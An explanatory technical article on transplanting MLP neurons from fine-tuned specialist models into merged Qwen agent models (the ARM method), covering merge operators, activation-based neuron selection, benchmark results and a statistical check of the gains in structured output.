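# Transplanting neurons between language models: can activation tracing protect specific capabilities during merging?

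## What does it mean to transplant a neuron from one model to another, and why do it?

Neuron transplantation changes what a neural network can do without training it. An engineer copies a few hidden units and their attached weights from one model and writes them over the units in the same positions in a second model. With large language models, the second model is usually a merged one, made by combining the weights of several fine-tuned models into a single set. The transplant is an attempt to restore a skill that the merge weakened. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, estimated that roughly 30 percent of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable language models, came from merging.

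A model fine-tuned for one kind of task can do badly at another. *ARM* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a transplant method for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many turns. It started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and three specialists that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. One handles airline and retail customer service, one does office work across several applications, and one runs operating-system commands and shops on the web. The customer-service specialist scored 43.8 on τ-bench, where a model serves simulated customers, but 2.9 on OfficeBench, a test of office automation. The office specialist scored 37.5 on OfficeBench but 16.1 on τ-bench, half what Qwen3-8B scored there before any fine-tuning.

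A team that wants all these skills could keep three models and send each request to the right one, but it would have to store and serve all three, and no model would be well suited to a job that needs two skills at once. It could instead train one model on everything, but that requires all the training data in one place and, as Feng and colleagues note, a lot of debugging across mismatched tool formats. Merging the models requires neither the combined data nor this debugging.

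### One neuron in a gated MLP

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its state or residual stream. The model is a stack of layers called transformer blocks. In each block, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token's state separately. Both steps add their results to the state. After the last block, the model predicts the next token from that state.

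The MLP consists of thousands of neurons working side by side. Qwen3 and many other current models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which comes from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Each neuron in it has three weight vectors, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out: a row $g_j$ of the gate matrix, a row $u_j$ of the up matrix and a column $d_j$ of the down matrix. If $x$ is the token's running state after normalisation, neuron $j$ adds to that state the vector

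$$\underbrace{\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)}_{\text{activation } a_j}\; d_j, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The activation $a_j$ is a single number that scales the column $d_j$, which sets the direction in which the neuron changes the state. Suppose the gate product $g_j \cdot x$ is 2 and the up product $u_j \cdot x$ is 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron adds about 5.3 times $d_j$ to the state. With a gate product of −4 and the same up product, the activation is about −0.2 and the neuron is nearly off. Activations can also be strongly negative, because the up product can be negative.

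Transplanting neuron $j$ means overwriting all three of its vectors in the receiving model, the backbone, with the donor's. Attention weights and all other neurons stay the same. The copied neuron responds to any input exactly as it did in the donor, but its input now comes from the backbone's earlier layers. It will fire when it did in the donor only to the extent that those layers produce a similar running state.

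There is some evidence that a few neurons can matter a lot. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of the same family, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. But they picked the weakest activations afresh on each forward pass, so different neurons may matter for different text. The result therefore doesn't show that a skill depends on one small, fixed set of neurons.

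### Merging, and how skills interfere

Merging combines the weights of several models of the same architecture into one model, with no further training. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models, whereas an ensemble has to run them all and combine their answers (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*).

Uniform averaging sets each weight to its mean across the models. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried it mainly on models fine-tuned for the same task with different settings, which is easier than combining models with different skills. Even so, the uniform average of 72 image classifiers scored 79.97 percent on the ImageNet test, slightly below the best single model at 80.38. Adding models to the average one at a time and keeping only those that helped on held-out data raised the score to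 81.03.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the field its notation. A task vector is what fine-tuning changed, weight by weight: $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{base}}$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model. Task arithmetic adds the vectors back to the base model with a scaling factor $\lambda$, which its users normally tune on held-out data:

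$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t.$$

Averaging three specialists means setting $\lambda = 1/3$. With image classifiers, adding two task vectors kept 98.9 percent of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2 percent.

Other operators are meant to keep the task vectors from interfering with each other. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, the top 20 percent in its standard recipe. For each weight, it then compares the total size of the positive and negative changes and averages only the changes with the larger total. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which sets a random fraction $p$ of each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, leaving the expected output of each linear layer unchanged.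 Engineers then merge the resulting vectors with another method, often TIES. *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) works layer by layer, using the angle $\theta$ between task vectors. For two models, it puts a weight of $2\cos\theta/(1+\cos\theta)$ on their average and the remainder on the base model, so a larger angle keeps the merge closer to the base.

Interference is the loss of one specialist model's skill when its weights are combined with another's. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model, fine-tuning for tool calls raises it to 0.502, and fine-tuning for office work lowers it to 0.498. Averaging the two fine-tuned values gives 0.500, which erases both changes, and task arithmetic gives the same result for every $\lambda$. If the office change were slightly smaller, say −0.0015, TIES would keep the +0.002 and discard the office change. DARE with $p = 0.9$ makes a collision unlikely,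 since both changes survive only 1% of the time, but 81% of the time neither survives, and any change that does survive is ten times too large. DARE relies on these errors averaging out over many weights.

Averaging can also weaken a change that no other specialist opposes. If only one of three specialists changed a weight, averaging cuts that change to a third. Yadav and colleagues identified both this effect and the conflict between changes of opposite sign. They found sign conflicts even between two models, and more as the number of models grew. Merging can lower performance substantially. For the language model T5-large, separate specialists averaged 88.8 on their tasks, while uniform averaging reached 59.6 and TIES with tuned settings reached 76.9. A single model trained on all the tasks scored 88.1, so one set of weights could handle all of them.

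The damage is clearer in agents. Feng and colleagues applied the standard operators to their three Qwen3-8B specialists and to a parallel set built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| | τ-bench, Qwen3 | OfficeBench, Qwen3 | τ-bench, Qwen2.5 | OfficeBench, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.0 | 2.9 | 18.1 | 24.2 |
| Best specialist | 43.8 | 37.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 |
| Uniform averaging | 19.1 | 49.8 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
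| Task arithmetic | 22.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 43.3 | 13.3 | 2.9 |
| TIES with DARE | 23.6 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| Model Stock | 32.3 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 36.4 |

Averaging the Qwen3 specialists produced a model that was better at office work than the office specialist but less than half as good at customer service as the customer-service specialist. The same averaging on Qwen2.5 nearly eliminated the office skill, leaving it far below its level before fine-tuning. Model Stock's Qwen3 merge scored almost exactly the same as the base model on the office and customer-service tests, which is what its formula would give if the specialists' changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

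These numbers probably understate the operators' performance somewhat, since Feng and colleagues ran them largely at default settings and did not tune them to the benchmarks. But *Souper-Model* (2025) also reports severe regressions in tool use after TIES and DARE merges. Merging does better on standard language-model benchmarks. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), task arithmetic improved steadily as more specialists were merged, while TIES stayed close to the base model. A good average on broad tests is therefore weak evidence that a merged model can still call a tool.

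### Why a tool call is fragile

A tool call is text that a program has to read, often written in JSON, a notation that stores data as named fields between braces and quotation marks. A person hardly notices one odd word in a prose answer, but a parser rejects the whole output if a quotation mark is missing or there is a stray backslash, even when the intended action was sensible. A merge that shifts the model's probabilities only slightly can therefore turn a success into a complete failure if the shift affects one of these formatting tokens.

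The problem gets worse over many turns. A model that writes each call correctly 99% of the time completes a 20-call task without an error about 82% of the time. At 95% per call, that falls to 36%. This calculation treats errors as independent and any single error as fatal to the task. Real environments usually return an error message, which gives the model a chance to recover, but the failed attempt stays in the transcript that the model continues from.

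Feng and colleagues published transcripts of merged models with both kinds of problem. In an office task about scheduling meetings for the three best students, the model wrapped its entire JSON action in quotation marks inside another field, followed it with an action reporting that it was stuck, and failed. In an airline task, the model tried to update the passengers on a reservation and got an error. It then cancelled the reservation and tried to book a new one, but the payment did not add up, and it repeated the failing booking many times. The calls in the airline task may all have been well-formed, but their content was wrong.

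Broken syntax does not explain most of the loss. The Model Stock merge of the Qwen2.5 specialists scored 36.4 on OfficeBench, so it failed nearly two thirds of the tasks. Feng and colleagues counted 9 office episodes out of 106 in which the evaluator could not parse the merge's final output, or roughly one in seven failures.

### Why siblings share neuron positions

Copying neuron 512 of layer 10 from a specialist into a merged model makes sense only if position 512 has the same job in both. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Crisostomi gives the argument for an ordinary MLP with input weights $W$, output weights $V$ and an activation function $\phi$ that acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Reordering the rows of $W$ and the columns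 of $V$ to match gives

$$V P^{\top} \phi(P W x) = V P^{\top} P\, \phi(W x) = V \phi(W x),$$

because $\phi$ gives the same values in whatever order the neurons stand, and $P^{\top}P$ undoes the shuffle. In a gated MLP the same holds if the gate rows, up rows and down columns all move together. A layer of only ten neurons already has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

Two models trained separately from random starting weights end up with their neurons in unrelated orders. Neuron 512 of one may do roughly what neuron 7,031 of the other does, or have no counterpart, so a transplant by position would put it in the wrong place. Averaging fails for the same reason. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) traces the high loss of directly averaged networks to differences in neuron order and scale. Researchers can try to align the neurons first,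 for example by pairing those whose activations agree over the same inputs, but models with different architectures may not have the same number of neurons.

Sibling models avoid the problem because they start out identical. When fine-tuning begins, neuron 512 of layer 10 is the same neuron in all three specialists, and ordinary fine-tuning changes it very little. Yu and colleagues found that individual weights typically changed by no more than 0.002. Song and Zheng describe pre-training as anchoring each hidden unit to a functional role that fine-tuned versions then share. Much of the support for this is indirect and comes from siblings merging far better than unrelated models do. But when models had continued pre-training on large amounts of new text, Yu and colleagues saw changes of around 0.03, fifteen times larger, and DARE stopped working. A specialist with that history is therefore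 a less safe donor, even if it shares a base model with the recipient.

So transplanting a neuron by position is at least well defined for ordinary siblings. But the neuron it overwrites is a blend of contributions from every specialist, and the other skills may depend on that blend. Does copying selected neurons from a specialist restore the skill that merging damaged, and does it leave the other skills intact?

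## How are the neurons chosen and copied, step by step?

ARM, short for Agent-Role Merging, chooses neurons by how active they are in the parts of a transcript where a model calls a tool or gives its final answer. It first builds several ordinary merges of the specialists and keeps the one whose most active neurons best match the specialists' own. For each task on which that merge is still weak, ARM overwrites some of the merge's neurons with those of the task's specialist. It leaves alone any neuron that is also among the most active on another task.

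Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained the three specialists that ARM merges in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote all the training transcripts, including the users' messages and the tools' replies. They produced 90,000 transcripts for customer service, 30,000 for office work, and 15,000 for operating-system commands, web shopping and web browsing. The fine-tuning updated all the weights, including those in the attention steps and the MLPs.

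### Six candidate merges

Let $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ be the specialists and $o$ a merge operator, such as averaging. Each operator gives one candidate:

$$M_o = o(E_1, E_2, E_3).$$

Feng and colleagues used six operators: uniform averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, TIES with DARE, Model Stock, and WIDEN, which splits weights into magnitudes and directions before combining them. Building six merges takes little compute, and no single operator did well with both sets of specialists. Testing all six on an agent benchmark would be slow, because each model would have to work through hundreds of multi-turn tasks. ARM therefore compares the merged models' activations instead of their benchmark scores.

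It does this on four tasks: τ-bench, OfficeBench, and the WebShop and operating-system parts of AgentBench, a collection of agent tests. One of the three specialists covers both AgentBench tasks.

### Marking the role spans

A transcript of a retail conversation contains the customer's messages, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' replies. Only the tool calls can change the shop's records. ARM measures activity only on a role span, the tokens that serve one purpose. If a response has 300 tokens of reasoning and a 40-token tool call, the call would get only 12 percent of the weight in an average over the whole response.

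A parser, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, finds the span, so the same transcript always gives the same tokens. If a transcript has no span of the right kind, ARM skips it. The calibration set, which serves only to record activations, has 699 tasks and 1,240 transcripts, none of them from the test data:

| Task | Role span | Source of calibration data | Tasks | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
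| τ-bench | Tool calls | Retail, training split | 500 | 500 |
| OfficeBench | Final answer in JSON | Tasks with one application | 93 | 372 |
| WebShop | Action and its arguments | Development split | 26 | 208 |
| Operating system | Action and its arguments | Development split | 80 | 160 |

The table follows Feng and colleagues, but they probably swapped the labels of the last two rows. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 operating-system tasks and 80 WebShop tasks in the development split. The totals are the same either way.

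Feng and colleagues took several transcripts per task from the smaller sources to balance the datasets. ARM ranks neurons separately for each task, so the extra transcripts do not make a task count for more. They only make its ranking less noisy, and eight transcripts of one task probably reduce the noise less than eight different tasks would.

### Scoring the neurons

The candidates and the specialists then read the calibration transcripts while ARM records their activations. A neuron's score, or saliency, is its average absolute activation on the role span. For neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ of model $M$, on task $b$, it is

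$$s_{\ell,j}(M; b) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_b}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{t \in T_b(x)} |z_{\ell,j}(t)|\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_b$ is the set of calibration transcripts for the task, $T_b(x)$ the positions of the role-span tokens in transcript $x$, and $z_{\ell,j}(t)$ the neuron's activation at token $t$.

Suppose a neuron's activations are 4, −2 and 3 on a three-token span in one transcript, and 1 and −1 on a two-token span in another. The averages of the absolute values are 3 and 1, so the score is their mean, 2. Each transcript counts equally, however long its span, and a negative activation counts as much as a positive one of the same size.

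The formula takes the mean over the span, not the maximum, and Feng and colleagues describe the same average on their project page. The choice is important for formatting because the mean may pass over neurons that matter at just one critical token. For example, a neuron with an activation of 20 on the closing brace of a 40-token tool call and zero everywhere else has a mean of 0.5, so it ranks below a neuron that stays at 1 throughout the call. Ranking by the maximum would put the first neuron far above the second.

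Feng and colleagues do not specify which number they record in a gated MLP. Their term "post-activation vector" could mean the gate's output, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)$, or the full product of that output and $u_j \cdot x$. The two can rank neurons differently. For example, a neuron with $g_j \cdot x = 2$ and $u_j \cdot x = 3$ has a gate output of 1.8 and a full product of 5.3, while one with $g_j \cdot x = 4$ and $u_j \cdot x = 0.5$ has a gate output of 3.9 and a full product of 2.0. The full product is the more natural choice because it scales the neuron's output. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses it for a smaller Qwen3 model.

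That work also scores each neuron by the difference between its mean activation on one task and on a comparison task, adjusted for how much the activation varies within each task. ARM's score has no such comparison, so a neuron that is very active on all text ranks high for every task. The protection step described below keeps most of these neurons out of the transplant.

ARM keeps the top fraction $k$ of neurons in each layer:

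$$S_\ell(M; b) = \mathrm{TopK}_j\big(s_{\ell,j}(M; b),\ \lceil k\, d_{\text{ff}} \rceil\big),$$

where $d_{\text{ff}}$ is the number of neurons in a layer. The salient set $S(M; b)$ contains the chosen neurons from all layers. In the configuration that Qwen published for Qwen3-8B, the model has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in total. With $k$ at 10 percent, ARM keeps 1,229 per layer and 44,244 overall. Ranking within layers prevents those with larger activations from filling the whole set, but it also gives the same quota to layers that may contribute little to the skill.

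### Choosing the backbone

The Activation-Overlap Score (AOS) measures how far a candidate and a specialist have the same salient neurons. It divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. If $E_b$ is the specialist for task $b$,

$$\mathrm{AOS}(M_o; b) = \frac{|S(M_o; b) \cap S(E_b; b)|}{|S(M_o; b) \cup S(E_b; b)|}.$$

The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. ARM averages it over the four tasks and picks the candidate with the highest mean:

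$$o^\star = \arg\max_o \frac{1}{4} \sum_b \mathrm{AOS}(M_o; b).$$

The winning candidate becomes the backbone. This was the uniform average for the Qwen3 specialists and Model Stock for the Qwen2.5 specialists. A candidate can have the highest mean score and still be weak on one task. For example, a candidate with scores of 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.80 would beat one with 0.88 on all four tasks. ARM relies on the later transplant to repair the weak task.

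The six Qwen3 candidates had average overlaps (AOS) of roughly 0.85 to 0.93. Two sets of equal size with scores in this range share about 92 to 96 percent of their members, so even the worst merges had almost the same highly active neurons as the specialists. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning changes individual weights very little. The transplant therefore seldom adds a neuron that was inactive in the merge. It mostly replaces the blended weights of neurons that already fire strongly with the specialist's weights.

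AOS cannot detect every kind of damage, because it compares which neurons are active, not what they add to the residual stream. For example, a merge could change every down column in the last layer without affecting the AOS, since no later neuron takes the result as input, but the model's predictions could change a great deal.

### Deciding what to copy

ARM next compares the backbone's performance with the specialists' on a separate development set. It treats the tasks with the largest performance gaps as weak and transplants neurons only for those. Feng and colleagues give no threshold for the gap, so anyone repeating the procedure has to choose one.

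Let $M$ now be the backbone. To repair task $b$, ARM first collects the neurons that are salient in the backbone for any other task. This is the protected set:

$$P_b = \bigcup_{b' \neq b} S(M; b').$$

It then takes the donor's salient neurons for task $b$ and removes the protected ones:

$$T_b = S(E_b; b) \setminus P_b.$$

ARM uses activations in the backbone to choose which neurons to protect, and activations in the donor to start its list of neurons to copy. *Transport and Merge* (2026), a method for models with different architectures, also ranks neurons by mean absolute activation, but it ranks the receiving model's neurons rather than the donor's and replaces the top 128. With overlaps as high as those above, the two methods would still select similar neurons.

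ARM then overwrites each neuron $j$ in $T_b$ with the donor's version:

$$g_j \leftarrow g_j^{\text{donor}}, \qquad u_j \leftarrow u_j^{\text{donor}}, \qquad d_j \leftarrow d_j^{\text{donor}}.$$

The copy is all or nothing. ARM does not blend the donor's weights with the backbone's or rescale them.

Feng and colleagues report that the transplant sets for τ-bench, OfficeBench and WebShop were each roughly 2 to 3 percent, but give no figure for the operating-system task. If those are percentages of all MLP neurons, each set would contain about 8,800 to 13,300 neurons in Qwen3-8B. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so a transplant would replace roughly 110 to 160 million weights, or between 1.3 and 2 percent of the model.

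The paper does not state the value of $k$ used for the final models. It plots salient sets at 10 percent and reports tests of values from 10 to 50 percent. If the final value was 10 percent, protection must have removed 70 to 80 percent of the donor's salient neurons to leave a set of 2 to 3 percent. A larger $k$ would mean that it removed even more. Either way, most of the neurons that ARM identifies as important for a skill would not reach the merged model.

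The procedure takes little compute compared with model training. Tracing one candidate on one task took about half an hour on a single Nvidia H20 GPU, so tracing six candidates on four tasks took about 12 GPU-hours. The merge and transplant then took under 20 minutes. The 12 GPU-hours do not include tracing the specialists, which would add about 2 GPU-hours at the same rate, or running the backbone on the development set.

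### An example with 100 neurons

Take a model with a single layer of 100 neurons and set $k$ to 10 percent, so that every salient set has ten members. Suppose the merge is weak at tool calls but does well at office answers and web actions, and that tracing gives these sets:

| Model and task | Salient neurons |
|---|---|
| Donor, tool calls | 3, 8, 14, 21, 27, 35, 42, 58, 66, 90 |
| Backbone, tool calls | 3, 8, 14, 21, 27, 35, 47, 51, 73, 88 |
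| Backbone, office answers | 8, 14, 19, 30, 42, 55, 61, 70, 84, 97 |
| Backbone, web actions | 5, 14, 21, 30, 39, 55, 62, 77, 84, 93 |

The donor and the backbone share six neurons for tool calls (3, 8, 14, 21, 27 and 35). Together, their sets contain 14 different neurons, so the AOS is 6/14, or 0.43. Two random sets of ten would share one neuron on average, for an AOS of about 1/19, or 0.05. The overlap is thus far above chance, though well below what Feng and colleagues measured in real merges.

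The protected set is the 16 neurons that are salient for office answers or web actions. Four of them (8, 14, 21 and 42) are also in the donor's set. ARM removes these four from the donor's set and copies the remaining six, which are 3, 27, 35, 58, 66 and 90.

Neurons 8, 14, 21 and 42 keep their merged weights, even though all four are among the donor's most active during tool calls. Neurons 47, 51, 73 and 88 also stay as they are. They are highly active in the backbone during tool calls but not in the donor, and ARM has no step for reducing their activity. If that activity is part of what went wrong in the merge, it continues after the transplant.

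A second transplant can undo part of the first. Suppose office answers also need repair, and neuron 58 is salient in the office specialist. ARM computes the backbone's salient sets once, before any copying, and neuron 58 is not in the backbone's set for tool calls. ARM therefore doesn't protect it, and replaces the version just copied from the tool-call donor with the office specialist's version. Neurons 3, 27 and 35 are protected because they were already in the backbone's set. With real overlaps of around 90 percent, few neurons would be overwritten this way, and adding each copied neuron to the protected set would prevent it.

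### Limits of the procedure

Protection keeps a neuron's weights fixed, but its activation can still change. Suppose a protected neuron in layer 20 has a gate product of 2 and an up product of 3 during office work, so its activation is 5.3. Copied neurons in layer 10 alter the running state that reaches it. If the gate product falls to 1, the activation drops to 2.2, even though the neuron's three vectors have not changed. A copied neuron does not affect the activations of others in its own layer for the current token, because they all read the state before any of them adds to it. Each copied weight probably differs only slightly from the one it replaces, but around ten thousand neurons change at once, and the procedure does not limit their combined effect on later layers.

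The cutoff is also sharp. With $k$ at 10 percent, the neuron ranked 1,229th in its layer for office work has full protection and the one ranked 1,230th has none, even if their scores are nearly equal. Raising $k$ protects more neurons but also lengthens the list of donor neurons to copy.

ARM does not directly protect skills outside the calibration set. The τ-bench calibration data comes only from retail, but 50 of the 165 test tasks are about airlines. The office calibration data covers tasks with one application, while the test tasks need two or three. Neurons needed for these test tasks are protected only if they are also salient in the calibration transcripts. That is plausible for neurons that handle the general format of a tool call, but less so for those that handle the rules on changing a flight. Ordinary conversation, mathematics and refusing harmful requests have no calibration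 tasks either, so ARM could overwrite a neuron essential to one of them without detecting a conflict.

ARM never repairs neurons that several tasks share, so any damage merging does to them remains. All four tasks require text in a strict format, and the neurons that help produce braces, quotation marks and field names may well be salient for more than one task. In the top-10-percent sets from Qwen3, about 41 percent of neurons were shared between tasks even when Feng and colleagues traced only the role spans. ARM is therefore better suited to repairing skills specific to one environment, such as knowing when to use a certain tool, than general formatting skills.

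ARM also doesn't repair attention, which a model needs to copy a reservation number from a tool's reply into its next call. Qwen3-8B has about 1.5 billion attention weights, or 18 percent of the model, based on Qwen's configuration. Merging blended the specialists' changes to these weights, as it did in the MLPs, and the transplant leaves them blended.

ARM also measures activity on fixed transcripts, whereas an agent's own actions determine what it reads next. A merged model that makes an odd call early on may end up in a situation that no calibration transcript covers. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *BACAM* to both fixed prompts and transcripts from a specialist, because a small change in the weights can alter one action and so change everything that follows. Their method runs the merged model in the environments and trains the merge on the resulting transcripts,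 which takes far more computation than reading activations from existing ones. They did not compare their method with ARM, so it is unclear how much ARM loses by relying on fixed transcripts.

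## Did the transplant protect tool calls and structured output?

The transplant improved tool use in both sets of models that Feng and colleagues tested, but it recovered less than half of the performance lost in merging. In the Qwen2.5 set, fewer office episodes ended in output the evaluator could not parse, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. There is no such count for the Qwen3 set.

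Feng and colleagues applied ARM to three Qwen3-8B specialists and to three Qwen2.5-7B specialists trained with the same recipe. The specialists' training covered four of the benchmarks (τ-bench, OfficeBench, WebShop and the operating-system tasks) but not DB-bench, which tests work with databases, or AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. The researchers compared ARM with the six ordinary merges that served as its candidates, and with AIM and NeuronMerge, two methods that use activations to guide a merge. They did not tune these baselines, whereas ARM used a development set to decide which skills to repair.

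For the Qwen3 models, the backbone was the uniform average:

| Benchmark (tasks) | Base | Best specialist | Backbone | ARM | Change from backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (165) | 32.0 | 43.8 | 19.1 | 28.5 | +9.4 |
| OfficeBench (106) | 2.9 | 37.5 | 49.8 | 44.9 | −4.9 |
| Operating system (144) | 13.2 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 35.4 | +8.3 |
| WebShop (200) | 30.5 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 62.9 | −0.9 |
| DB-bench (300) | 41.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 47.7 | +3.0 |
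| AlfWorld (50) | 24.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 | +2.0 |
| Mean of the four familiar | 19.7 | 43.8 | 40.0 | 42.9 | +3.0 |
| Mean of all six | 24.0 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 44.6 | +2.8 |

For the Qwen2.5 models, it was the Model Stock merge:

| Benchmark (tasks) | Base | Best specialist | Backbone | ARM | Change from backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (165) | 18.1 | 28.7 | 16.4 | 22.0 | +5.6 |
| OfficeBench (106) | 24.2 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 40.3 | +3.9 |
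| Operating system (144) | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 28.5 | −3.4 |
| WebShop (200) | 55.9 | 65.6 | 63.0 | 64.2 | +1.2 |
| DB-bench (300) | 50.3 | 37.7 | 51.0 | 51.3 | +0.3 |
| AlfWorld (50) | 58.0 | 44.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | +6.0 |
| Mean of the four familiar | 32.4 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 38.8 | +1.8 |
| Mean of all six | 39.6 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 45.7 | +2.3 |

"Best specialist" is the highest of the three specialists' scores on each benchmark, so no single model achieved every score in the column. The changes in the means use unrounded figures.

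### The backbone did more than the transplant

In both sets, ARM had the highest six-benchmark mean of any merged model, followed by the backbone. AIM scored 39.5 on Qwen3 and 36.9 on Qwen2.5, and NeuronMerge scored 25.5 and 42.1.

Most of ARM's lead over a typical merge came from choosing a good backbone. The six Qwen3 candidates averaged 31.9 and the one ARM chose scored 41.8, so the choice added about 10 points over a random pick. The transplant then added 2.8 points. For Qwen2.5, the choice added about 15 points and the transplant added 2.3.

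The transplant's effect also differed a lot between benchmarks. On Qwen3, it raised the τ-bench and operating-system scores by 8 to 9 points but lowered the office score by about 5. The backbone was already 12 points better at office work than the office specialist, so the transplant only needed to preserve that skill. If the drop is real, protecting the most active office neurons was not enough to do so. On Qwen2.5, the operating-system score fell from 31.9 to 28.5, below the score of the model before any fine-tuning.

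Feng and colleagues give two further measures of balance. One is the lowest of the six benchmark scores, which rose from 19.1 to 28.5 on Qwen3 and from 16.4 to 22.0 on Qwen2.5. The lowest score was always on τ-bench, so this measure repeats the τ-bench result. The other divides each score by the best specialist's and takes the harmonic mean of the six ratios, which gives low ratios more influence. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 on Qwen3 and from 0.95 to 1.04 on Qwen2.5. With only the four familiar benchmarks, it would have risen from 0.78 to 0.95 and from 0.82 to 0.91. The merged models became more balanced but still scored below the specialists on the skills those specialists had learned.

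### Tool calls improved but did not recover

On τ-bench, the Qwen3 backbone was 24.7 points behind the customer-service specialist, and the transplant closed 38 percent of that gap. On Qwen2.5, it closed 46 percent of a 12.3-point gap.

On Qwen3, ARM still scored only 28.5, below the 32.0 that the base model scored with no agent training. Model Stock and NeuronMerge did better on this benchmark, with 32.3 and 32.7. Both stayed close to the base model's scores and gained almost none of the office skill, so neither is a better generalist than ARM. But a team that cared mainly about customer service would have done better with the original Qwen3-8B than with ARM. On Qwen2.5, ARM had the best τ-bench score of any merge, 22.0, compared with the base model's 18.1.

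The τ-bench score averages the success rates on airline and retail tasks, so the 50 airline tasks count as much as the 115 retail tasks. ARM's calibration data came only from retail. Feng and colleagues report only the average, but separate scores would help show whether the copied neurons carry a general skill at calling tools or knowledge of one shop's procedures.

They also give no count of malformed tool calls on τ-bench. They do publish three airline episodes in which the backbone failed and ARM succeeded, and none of them turns on syntax:

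- In the first, the backbone got stuck in the booking loop described earlier. ARM looked up the reservation, searched for a direct flight and finished the task.
- In the second, the backbone looked up several unrelated reservations and cancelled the wrong one. ARM cancelled the right one.
- In the third, the backbone stopped without sending the customer a compensation certificate. ARM sent one for 50 dollars.

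The operating-system results support the same conclusion. On Qwen3, the environment rejected a malformed action in 3 of 144 episodes with the backbone and in 2 with ARM, yet ARM solved 12 more tasks. Better formatting can explain at most one of those 12. Episodes that ran out of steps fell from 18 to 12, which could explain more of them. On Qwen2.5, malformed actions fell from one to none, while episodes that ran out of steps rose from 23 to 27. Neither model produced a malformed action on WebShop in either set.

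One published operating-system episode shows a difference in reasoning. The task appears to have required counting the distinct characters in a file containing "abc". The backbone's commands were valid, but they counted lines without first splitting the text into characters, and gave the answer 1. ARM first put each character on its own line and correctly answered 3. Feng and colleagues attribute the backbone's error to a newline at the end of the file, but the backbone's commands remove that newline before counting, so it makes no difference.

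The transplant may therefore have changed which actions the models chose more than how they wrote them. This is compatible with how ARM selects neurons. A tool call's tokens include the tool's name and arguments as well as brackets and quotation marks, so a neuron active on them may contribute to choosing the action, formatting the call or both.

### Structured output: four fewer invalid episodes

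The most direct evidence on formatting comes from OfficeBench with the Qwen2.5 models. The evaluator could not parse the final output in 9 of 106 episodes (8.5%) with the backbone and 5 of 106 (4.7%) with ARM.

Feng and colleagues show three of the repaired episodes. One is the meeting-scheduling task described earlier. In another, the backbone wrote the whole template for its reasoning and answer as literal text inside a field. In the third, the backbone's output was unreadable because it contained an invalid escape sequence (a backslash followed by a character that JSON does not allow there). ARM wrote valid actions and completed the task in all three. These are selected successes, and the paper shows none of the five episodes in which ARM's output was invalid.

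A difference of four episodes is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of episodes as separate samples, gives about a 41 percent chance of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally reliable. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the rate of invalid output runs from a reduction of 10 percentage points to an increase of 3.

Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired test, which compares them task by task, could be more sensitive. But even if ARM repaired four episodes and broke none, the case most favourable to it, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.125. The evidence would be weaker if ARM repaired more than four and broke some others.

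The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the sample needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 8.5 to 4.7 percent at the 5 percent significance level:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.085 \times 0.915 + 0.047 \times 0.953\big]}{(0.085-0.047)^2} \approx 665.$$

That is about 665 episodes for each model, more than six times the number Feng and colleagues ran. A paired design could need fewer. Running the same 106 tasks six times would help, but repeating a task provides less information than trying a new one.

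The Qwen2.5 office score rose from 36.4 to 40.3, a gain of about four tasks. Better formatting could explain the entire gain if all four extra valid outputs led to success. Three published episodes fit that explanation, but it can't be checked without results for every episode.

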